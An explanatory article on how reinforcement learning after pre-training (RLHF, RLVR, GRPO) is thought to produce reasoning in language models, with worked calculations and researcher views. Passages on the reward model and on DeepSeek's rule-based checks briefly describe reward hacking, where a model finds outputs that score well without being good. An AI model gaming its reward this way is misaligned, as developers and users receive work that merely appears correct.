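# Why reinforcement learning after pre-training is thought to unlock reasoning, agents and scientific problem solving

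## How a language model is pre-trained and then trained by reward

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Companies build one in two broad phases. During pre-training, the network learns to predict how text continues, using a very large body of text. During post-training, developers turn that text predictor into a usable assistant, and since late 2024 a growing part of this work has been reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. A common view is that pre-training supplies knowledge of the world, while RL brings out long reasoning, work over many steps with tools, and the ability to solve scientific problems.

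Most of the public detail about training concerns open models. The developers of the leading commercial systems have not released full accounts of their training, as Lambert points out in *Training Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook. The most complete record is the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage in making two models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

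### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

In pre-training the next token is already on the page, so no person has to label anything. The model assigns a probability to the token that actually follows, and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes cost far more than mild doubt. Averaged over a text of N tokens, this is the next-token loss, or cross-entropy:

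loss = −(1/N) × the sum over t of log p(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change to each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million, which took well over half a million steps.

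A model trained only to predict text learns facts and logic because varied text is hard to predict without them. A sentence that begins "The capital of Mongolia is" has one likely continuation, and only a model that has stored the fact can give it a high probability. The last line of a worked sum depends on the lines above it, and the value that a computer program prints depends on what the program did to its variables. The larger Olmo 3 model saw about 170 tokens of text for each of its parameters, so it could not lower its loss far by storing documents word for word. Learning patterns that recur across many documents, including common steps of argument and calculation, lowers the loss more for the space it takes. These are only incentives, though, and shortcuts also lower the loss. A model that cannot do a sum can still lower its loss somewhat by guessing a plausible-looking number.

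Test scores from before any RL partly support the argument. Ettinger and colleagues' larger base model (the model before fine-tuning) scored 75.3 out of 100 on Jeopardy quiz questions, 80.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 43.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A smaller experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, isolates the effect of the training text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 2.9 per cent of GSM8K problems at the start and 20.5 per cent after further next-token training on 150 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training first on 400 billion tokens of computer code and then on the maths raised the figure to 21.9 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent when general text replaced the code. This hints that reasoning learned from code carries over to arithmetic, but the gap is small, and mixing code and maths in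 a single stage gave a worse result (17.6 per cent) than maths alone.

### The stages between raw text and reward

Pre-training is now usually followed by mid-training, which keeps the same next-token prediction loss but uses selected data. For Olmo 3, this meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question answering, then a further stage of long documents that increased how much text the model can handle at once. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", written-out reasoning of the kind they wanted the finished model to produce. A modern base model has therefore often seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, which complicates any experiment that treats the base model as untrained in reasoning.

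The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses token by token. The calculation is almost the same as in pre-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the recipe of an earlier and smaller Olmo model, again uses a cross-entropy loss but counts it only on the assistant's tokens. SFT teaches the model a format and a manner of responding, so that it answers a question where a base model might continue with more questions. For a reasoning model, the example responses contain a long chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer.

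Both kinds of training are imitation, since the target is always text that already exists. RL from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used departure from it. In the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which Lambert treats as the founding recipe, people compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response they would prefer. The language model then wrote fresh responses, the reward model scored them, and training raised the probability of those with high scores. The quantity to maximise was

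average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Under enough training pressure a language model finds responses that score well without being good, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

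Many developers now replace part of this procedure with direct preference optimisation (DPO), as the Olmo 3 team did. DPO needs no reward model. It uses pairs of better and worse responses to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop of attempt and score but uses a program to do the scoring. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a later chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model can write any working but must put its final answer in a marked box. A script extracts that answer and compares it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For code, the script runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. Many different programs can pass such a test, which is why the method is named for verifiable rewards rather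 than right answers.

The Olmo 3 team used about 105,000 prompts at this stage, a tiny number compared with the trillions of tokens in pre-training text. The prompts covered maths, coding, following precise instructions and general chat. Chat responses have no exact check, so another language model graded them on a scale from 0 to 1. The "verifiable" in RLVR therefore describes only part of the training that now goes by that name. DeepSeek was stricter in training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its experiment in pure RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large runs. A rule-based check avoids that problem but looks only at the outcome, so it gives full reward to a correct answer reached by faulty working and none to a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

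Developers commonly use SFT, then preference training, then RLVR, but some vary the order. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without SFT, and the model's answers grew much longer during training. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the developers alternated SFT and RL. They started with SFT on a few thousand examples, followed by RL on reasoning problems, a second round of SFT that used some of the model's own outputs, and finally RL on a mixture of checkable problems and human preferences.

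How much effort each stage takes depends on who is training the model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pre-training and mid-training took about 47 of the 56 days of work, and the RL run took about five. The team later continued that run for another 21 days on a smaller set of machines. By contrast, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, in which post-training and RL rise from 5 per cent of their combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67 per cent to 7. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

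### One step of GRPO

The best-documented algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. (In RL, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, here the language model.) Any such algorithm needs to compare each reward with the reward to expect, because a reward of 1 is much more informative on a problem the model almost never solves than on one it always solves. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't use that network and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

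In each training step, the model first answers each question several times. The answers differ because a program samples each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each complete answer is called a rollout. DeepSeek generated 64 rollouts per question for its 2024 maths model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it generated 16 for each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million over the run's 10,400 steps. Generating rollouts takes more computing power than updating the model. In the run for the larger Olmo 3 model, rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the team used 20 machines to generate them and eight to update the model.

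Suppose the group has eight answers and the checker finds two of them correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25. To get the standard deviation, take each reward's distance from the mean and square it, which gives 0.5625 for each correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average of the eight squares is 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. GRPO then gives every answer an advantage:

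advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so in this step the correct answers together gain as much weight as the wrong ones lose.

The last part of the step updates the model's parameters. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely, in the context where they occurred. The calculation doesn't identify which line of a solution was decisive, so a pointless detour in a correct answer receives the same advantage as the key idea. The effects on detours tend to cancel only over many groups, because detours appear in both right and wrong answers.

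Two methods usually limit how much training changes the model. Clipping stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the answer. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a token in a correct answer that starts at a probability of 0.30 gets no further push in that round after reaching 0.36. A KL penalty like the one in RLHF may also keep the model close to a reference version, although the Olmo 3 team left it out and reported no loss of stability.

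The size of the update depends on how much the rewards in a group vary. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for one question is the product of a direction and a strength. The direction is the average parameter change that would make the correct answers more likely, minus the average change that would make the wrong answers more likely. The strength is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which equals √(k(G − k))/G for k correct answers out of G. For groups of eight, the strengths are as follows.

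| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success among eight attempts, but a group split evenly between successes and failures changes the model most overall. Some developers distrust dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that step and only subtracted the mean, which gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example.

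The top row of the table matters most for what RL can and cannot do. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. This is true even if the attempts used 80,000 tokens and one came within a line of the solution. The same happens when all eight answers are correct. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, so a group with no correct answer could still teach the model to format its output, though it taught nothing about the problem.

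Such silent groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, this probability is 66 per cent at p = 0.05 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. Larger groups help but take proportionally more compute, and even 64 attempts at the 1-per-cent problem all fail 53 per cent of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the same reasoning to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent, counting both groups with every attempt wrong and groups with every attempt right.

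Developers reduce this waste by choosing which problems to train on. The method in *DAPO* (2025) discards every question on which the model's attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results. The Olmo 3 team adopted a more efficient version of this filter, and for its smaller model it also removed in advance any problem that the model solved in more than five of eight tries. These filters concentrate computing on problems where the attempts differ, but they cannot produce a first success on a problem that the model never solves. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes occasional success as the basic condition of the method, because without it there is nothing to reinforce. A pre-trained model often meets this condition on a maths problem, but a network with random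 parameters practically never would, because it writes strings of unrelated tokens.

### Measuring success over several attempts

Researchers evaluate finished models using pass@k, the probability that a group of k attempts at a problem contains at least one correct answer, averaged over a set of problems. When k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 handwritten problems. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt each, and produced at least one working program for 70.2 per cent when given 100 attempts each.

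The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and note whether any succeeded, but the result then swings with luck. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of samples per problem (200 in their tests), counted the c correct ones, and asked what share of all possible selections of k samples would contain at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

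Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. In the earlier group, n = 8 and c = 2. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. For k = 4, 15 of the 70 possible selections contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

The formula with selections gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, whatever the model's true success rate. Putting the measured accuracy of 0.25 into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ instead gives 0.68, and estimates made this way are too low on average. An accuracy measured from a few samples is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and because the curve of pass@k against accuracy flattens as it rises, the overestimates raise the result less than the underestimates lower it.

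The result also depends on temperature, a sampling setting that controls how evenly the program spreads its draws over likely and unlikely tokens. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, where the attempts varied more. They also noted that pass@k reflects the success rate of a user with a perfect checker, who can pick out the one good program among a hundred. Someone who needs a single answer and cannot test it gets something closer to pass@1. Raising pass@1 towards what the model already reaches at a large k is called elicitation, and researchers disagree about how far a high pass@k shows that a model could already solve a problem.

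Both GRPO and pass@k predate the first commercial reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1 in September 2024 and reported that its accuracy kept rising with more RL and with more time spent thinking, but did not give the training method. DeepSeek published a method with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and other laboratories soon followed it. By 2026 RL was a standard stage of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models for maths, coding, agent work and other fields, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others, then combines these experts into a single system.

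## The argument for a division of labour, premise by premise

The argument that RL unlocks abilities which pre-training leaves unused has four premises:

1. Pre-training gives a model knowledge and component skills, such as algebra, programming and reading comprehension.
2. Learning to predict text does not by itself make the model use these to finish hard tasks.
3. Rewarding the model for good outcomes does.
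4. The abilities gained this way (long reasoning, acting over many steps with tools, scientific work) matter more than further stored knowledge would.

People can accept some of these premises and reject others. For example, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, credits imitation with most of the ability, which leaves a much smaller role for reward.

### Evidence for each premise

Premise 1 is the easiest to test, because researchers can examine a base model before any RL. They can use quizzes and school maths to measure what it has learned, and they can find out where a skill came from by training models on different text, as DeepSeek did when it compared code with general text. Showing that later RL draws on these particular skills is harder, because researchers have to vary the pre-training and then run the same RL on every version.

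Testing premise 2 requires a task that the base model fails even though it can do the parts. Łukasz Kaiser offered evidence of this kind in a talk, OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models* (2025). He co-invented the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the company's models solved about 35 per cent of the GSM8K school maths problems. The trend suggested that reaching 60 per cent would take hundreds of trillions of parameters and more text than the internet holds, so the researchers looked for another way.

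That forecast was too pessimistic about text prediction. The larger Olmo 3 base model is thousands of times smaller than the forecast size, yet it solved about 80 per cent of the same problems after mid-training that included written-out reasoning and before any RL. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible for ordinary web text than for text in general, and it becomes less so as developers add more worked reasoning to mid-training.

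The best evidence for premise 3 is a controlled comparison of one base model with and without RL, ideally alongside a third copy given a similar amount of supervised fine-tuning. The leading laboratories have mostly published before-and-after scores instead. Kaiser's example is AIME, a difficult American maths competition for high-school students. A GPT-4 model scored about 13 per cent, o1-preview 56 and o1 83, and by October 2025 OpenAI's newest models were above 90. Kaiser stressed that the RL used a modest number of maths and coding problems, whereas the earlier model had trained on almost the whole internet. However, o1 also wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from the reward and how much from longer answers or any earlier fine-tuning.

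Premise 4 is partly a judgement of value, so no training experiment can settle it. It helps to know whether models fail at useful tasks because they lack facts or because they use facts badly. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, gave an example of each problem in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can't work it out even with two years of thought, but someone with a Sudoku puzzle can keep trying possibilities and will easily recognise the right one. How much stored knowledge matters, and how much longer reasoning does, depends on the work that people want done.

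### Three meanings of "unlock"

Even people who accept all four premises can mean different things by "unlock". The most modest meaning is that RL makes a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve. Codex, for example, solved far more of its test problems with 100 attempts at each than with one. If RL had raised the single-attempt score to the 100-attempt level on those same problems, Codex would have become far more useful without being able to solve anything new.

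Greater reliability can still look like a new ability when a task has many steps. Yann Dubois, who co-leads one of OpenAI's post-training teams, explains in an interview (transcribed by thetranscriptdesk as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that an agent has some chance of making a mistake every few minutes, so longer runs are more likely to end in a wrong result. If any error ruins a 100-step task, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 37 per cent of such tasks. Raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent per step increases that to 90 per cent.

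A stronger meaning is that RL combines existing skills into new procedures. Kaiser's example is the question of when the San Francisco zoo opens today. A model without tools would have to recall the hours from its training text, and they may have changed since. A model that can write a search query, read a web page and pick out a time has the skills needed to look up the current hours. RL can reinforce the whole sequence of steps, including what to do when the first search fails, and the same procedure then works for any zoo. The example also supports premise 4, since one procedure replaces thousands of stored facts.

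A base model may almost never produce a new combination of steps, even if it often produces each step. If the model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 30 per cent of the time, it completes all ten with probability 0.3^10, or about six in a million. A hundred attempts will almost certainly all fail, so RL on the full task would have almost nothing to reinforce. But the model would complete a two-step version 9 per cent of the time, so about half of all groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Developers could start with the two-step version and lengthen the task as the model improves.

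The strongest meaning is that RL creates skills that were absent. The clearest case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which started with random parameters and no human games and ended with strategies that expert players had not used. For a language model, the equivalent would be learning an operation that appears nowhere in its pre-training text and that the base model cannot perform with any prompt.

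Two measurements on the base model help tell these cases apart: how often it completes the whole task over a very large number of attempts, and how well it does each step when researchers test that step alone. In each case below, the model usually succeeds after RL.

| What RL did | Base model on the whole task | Base model on each step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Made existing successes more reliable | Sometimes succeeds | Succeeds |
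| Combined existing skills | Almost never succeeds | Succeeds |
| Created a new skill | Never succeeds | Fails at one step or more |

Both measurements have flaws. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 blind guesses would include the right one 63 per cent of the time, and researchers have to read the working to rule out luck. A problem that a model "never" solves is only one it did not solve in the attempts sampled. A failure on a single step may also come from a badly worded prompt.

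Even a clear statement of one view can overlap with another. Ericsson (2025), in *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning*, argues that RL makes a model that can potentially reason do so reliably, without teaching it new facts or logical rules. Ericsson also credits RL with teaching the model when to express doubt, when to backtrack and how to string deductions together, which is closer to building a new procedure than to improving reliability alone.

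### What the builders of reasoning models think

The o1 researchers say their result appeared during training and that nobody had designed it. Hunter Lightman had spent most of two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve models at maths, partly with systems built for the purpose. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he recalls that a model trained with the new method beat all of those systems. Its chains of thought also looked different. When stuck, it would write that something was wrong, step back and look for another route. Lightman had doubted that a model that only produces one token after another would ever do this. Brown says the team had discussed how to build in such behaviour, then tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline, and found that "it develops these abilities almost emergently".

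These first-hand accounts leave out how often the underlying model backtracked before RL, and OpenAI keeps o1's raw chains of thought hidden. From this evidence, RL could have made an occasional behaviour reliable, or it could have assembled a new procedure from familiar parts. By Brown's account, many RL researchers in the late 2010s wanted systems to learn from scratch, regarded human data as a kind of impurity, and overlooked what training on large amounts of text could do. Many of them then lost faith in RL after GPT-3 succeeded without it. Brown took o1 as evidence that RL is powerful in combination with the other ingredients.

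Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 project, has stated the division of labour most explicitly. According to a written summary of a podcast interview, Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), he holds that pre-training supplies knowledge of the world and high-level concepts, and that RL teaches skills on top of them. Earlier RL systems for games had no such foundation and learned little more than reflexes. Before leaving OpenAI, Tworek also rejected the idea that pure RL is the only route to general intelligence. Kowalski, in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, reports his view that RL and pre-training each need the other to succeed. The episode notes for the interview Kowalski covers, The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), also call both "essential".

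But Tworek's idea of a skill is narrow. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of a later interview, gives the view that RL can improve a trained skill basically without limit, but that performance outside the training tasks is probably not very good. Ilge Akkaya, the third o1 researcher in the Sequoia interview, was more optimistic, saying that o1's training had generalised to many kinds of reasoning. Lightman gave a reason for doubt in the same interview, saying that o1 was already better than Lightman at competition maths but worse at software engineering.

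OpenAI's later progress does not settle that disagreement. In the interview from thetranscriptdesk, Dubois says the company applied the RL methods it had built for problems with checkable answers to realistic work. If models improved at realistic work because OpenAI trained them on it, we would expect the same gain under Tworek's view. A better test would be whether models also improved greatly at a kind of work that the RL had left out.

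### AlphaZero and the case for learning from experience

AlphaZero is the main inspiration for the view that RL can create abilities from nothing. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network to favour the moves the search selected and to predict the actual winner. The improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

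AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from human games. Brown says these games helped AlphaGo get started, but AlphaZero became much stronger without them, so human knowledge was useful in Go but not necessary.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI more broadly should now move in that direction. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. They expect that human data good enough to improve a strong model will soon run out, and they point out that human data doesn't contain new theorems and discoveries anyway. An agent's own experience, by contrast, gets richer as the agent gets better. They also think that human ratings limit what an agent can learn, because it cannot learn a strategy whose merit the raters fail to see. They want rewards to come from measurable consequences,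 such as a student's exam results or the tensile strength of a new material.

In one of their thought experiments, a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People gave up such explanations by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton conclude that agents must do the same. This is a strong argument for experiments in the natural sciences. It is weaker for mathematics, where a new theorem follows from axioms people already have, so a model could reach it by recombining what it learned from text.

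Their leading example from mathematics also began with human work. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. Its RL algorithm then generated another 100 million by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This is evidence that experience can greatly outgrow human data, but not that a system can start without human data. Silver and Sutton accept that game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones, and they want to combine self-discovery with the generality that models gained from human text. Sutton has since started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

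### Why developers do not start a language model this way

Self-play in Go produces a useful reward from the first game, because one side wins and the other loses even if both move at random. The opponent is a copy of the learner and improves with it, so the games stay evenly matched. The board has only 361 points, which limits the choices at each turn.

A language model with random parameters has none of these advantages. Suppose it draws each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 100,000, a typical size, and that a correct final answer, including the box around it, takes five particular tokens in a row. The chance of producing them at any given point is 1 in 10^25. An attempt of 10,000 tokens has about 10,000 places where they could start, so the chance per attempt is about 1 in 10^21. It would take about 200 trillion training runs as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's to produce one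 correct answer on average. Training would then also reinforce the thousands of meaningless tokens around that answer.

OpenAI ran into a milder form of this problem years before o1, when its Universe project tried to build an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project, now thinks it was far too early because rewards were so sparse, according to Web Directions' interview summary, *Andrej Karpathy*. He compares pre-training to a crude form of evolution, a practical way to give a network built-in knowledge before it learns by acting.

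Some researchers still want to introduce reward earlier, during pre-training. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, a 2025 position paper, reports that language models transfer their reasoning poorly to algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages. It attributes this to ordinary pre-training, which it says ties reasoning to knowledge, and proposes separating the two.

Kaiser takes a middle position. In the talk published by OpenAI, Kaiser says that a reasoning model must start from a pre-trained one that "has already some idea how to reason", and that RL then teaches the model to make better use of what it has. Kaiser would like to begin RL from weaker pre-trained models and expects the boundary between the two stages to become gradual. For now, RL's need for checkable answers limits how much it can take over from pre-training. During pre-training, a model can learn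 from a joke someone told in a bar, but no program can reliably check whether the joke was funny.

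## Why rewarding correct answers makes longer thinking useful

Checking only a model's final answer does not directly teach it how to reason. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that DeepSeek tried using the intermediate text in training R1 and found that it did not help. Yet models rewarded only for correct final answers learned to write much longer chains of thought, with checks, corrections and second methods, and they got more answers right. This happens because writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do calculations that it cannot finish within a single token, and because rewarding correct answers reinforces the kinds of attempts that succeed more often.

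### What a transformer gains from writing its steps down

A transformer produces each token by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers, however hard the token is to compute. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, all the steps have to fit within that fixed number of layers. Writing down intermediate results removes this limit, because each new token becomes part of the input and the next pass starts again from the first layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can run a calculation up to 60,000 layers deep.

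Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that the limit applies to a simple task. The model is given the links of two separate chains in jumbled order (7 leads to 3, 3 leads to 9 and so on) and a starting point, and has to name the last item on the chain containing that point. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can reliably do this in one step for chains of every length. But a transformer with a single layer can get almost every case right if it writes down each item as it reaches it.

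Written steps can help even when a model is deep enough to answer without them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies parity, which here means deciding whether a list of +1s and −1s contains an odd number of −1s. A small transformer with the right parameters could do this in one step. But researchers believe that the number of examples needed to find those parameters from lists and answers alone grows exponentially with the length of the list. If the examples also show the running result after each item, every step depends only on the previous result and the next item, and the model learns quickly.

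### How the reward lengthens the working

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem in a GRPO group. In four it answers quickly, and in the other four it checks its answer and corrects any mistake it finds. If one quick attempt and three careful ones are right, half the group is right, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The careful attempts total +2 and the quick ones −2. Every token gets the advantage of the attempt it belongs to, so phrases like "let me check that" become more likely, although the training program has no rule that rewards them. The next group will probably contain more careful attempts.

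Because all eight attempts are at the same problem, differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Models tend to write more on hard problems and also fail more often on them, so across a whole exam the longer answers may well be wrong more often.

Tsilivis and colleagues measured this process in small transformers that they trained from scratch on lists of 50 items. In one setting, a quarter of the training examples included the running results and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training, the models also wrote out the running results a quarter of the time, and were then right. Otherwise they guessed and were right half the time, which made overall accuracy 62.5 per cent. When the program always took the most likely token instead of sampling, the models gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after more than 10 million examples. After the researchers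 switched to RL, accuracy rose to 100 per cent within a tiny number of further examples, while the answers grew from one token to 50.

The speed of the change is easiest to work out for STaR, a simple RL method in which the model makes many attempts and then trains by imitation on the correct ones. If a share p of the attempts are long, all of those survive the filter, along with half of the short ones. The new share of long attempts is

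p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

so the odds of a long attempt, p/(1 − p), double in every round. A share of 25 per cent becomes 40, then 57, then 73. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the most likely output switches to the long form once the share passes one third. Even if only one attempt in a hundred starts out long, that takes just six rounds.

More generally, each round of this procedure multiplies the odds of a long attempt by the ratio of the long attempts' success rate to the short ones'. If long attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and short ones 40 per cent, the odds grow by half. If both succeed equally often, the odds don't change. RL of this kind therefore needs a model that already writes useful working sometimes. In another of the team's experiments, RL raised small models' accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers from almost zero to 100 per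 cent, even when as few as one in ten of their earlier training examples showed the working. With seven-digit numbers and the same proportion of working, the models didn't learn the long method during next-token training in any of three runs, and RL could not help.

The parity data contained perfect worked solutions, which makes the task tidier than real reasoning. In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems of which only 5 per cent kept their working. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a copy trained with working on every problem. GRPO soon raised its accuracy to the copy's level and then above it, by which point its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suggest that the model was drawing on its pre-training in this later phase.

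Longer answers are good evidence of better reasoning only when accuracy rises with them, because training can do too little to discourage long wrong answers. The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so training lowers the probability of each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens only a tenth as much as in one of 1,000 tokens. The usual remedy, listed in Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, is to average over all the tokens in the batch.

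The reward is also no higher for a direct solution. In the chain task, a model could score full marks by wandering back and forth until it happened to reach the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads to the direct route if enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. One step in the right direction from there clearly raises the chance of success. When the start is far from the end, an untrained model strays between the two chains for so long that its first steps barely affect the result, and its chance of reward is close to even. Without these easier problems, the time needed to learn grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

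The proof covers only a simplified, one-layer transformer with a slight initial preference for moving forward. The team therefore also trained an ordinary language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations at different levels of difficulty. Accuracy on level-15 problems was 52.9 per cent after training only on that level and 96.2 per cent after training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15. Training on a mix of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6 per cent, even though the level-15 problems were harder than any in that mix. The experiment used only one family of problems, but it suggests that a model can learn a procedure from short cases and then carry it through more steps.

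### What o1 and R1-Zero first demonstrated

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes. One plots accuracy against the compute spent on RL, and the other against test-time compute, the compute spent while answering. *Scaling inference* notes that accuracy on the second chart rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much compute as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people got excited about these results because they misread them. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could not work out how much compute a given gain took.

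The announcement also reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems on average with one attempt per problem. The 83 per cent that Kaiser quoted came from a majority vote over 64 attempts, and o1 reached 93 per cent when a learned scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. A single chain of thought therefore produced most of the improvement over the GPT-4 model in Kaiser's comparison.

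DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the first model whose RL training was publicly documented in detail. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose during RL from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with majority voting, according to the version of the work that DeepSeek published in *Nature* in September 2025. Over the same period, its average response grew from a few hundred tokens to more than 10,000. DeepSeek-R1, which also went through supervised stages, scored 79.8 per cent on the same benchmark, according to Nature Asia, so those stages added little to accuracy in competition maths.

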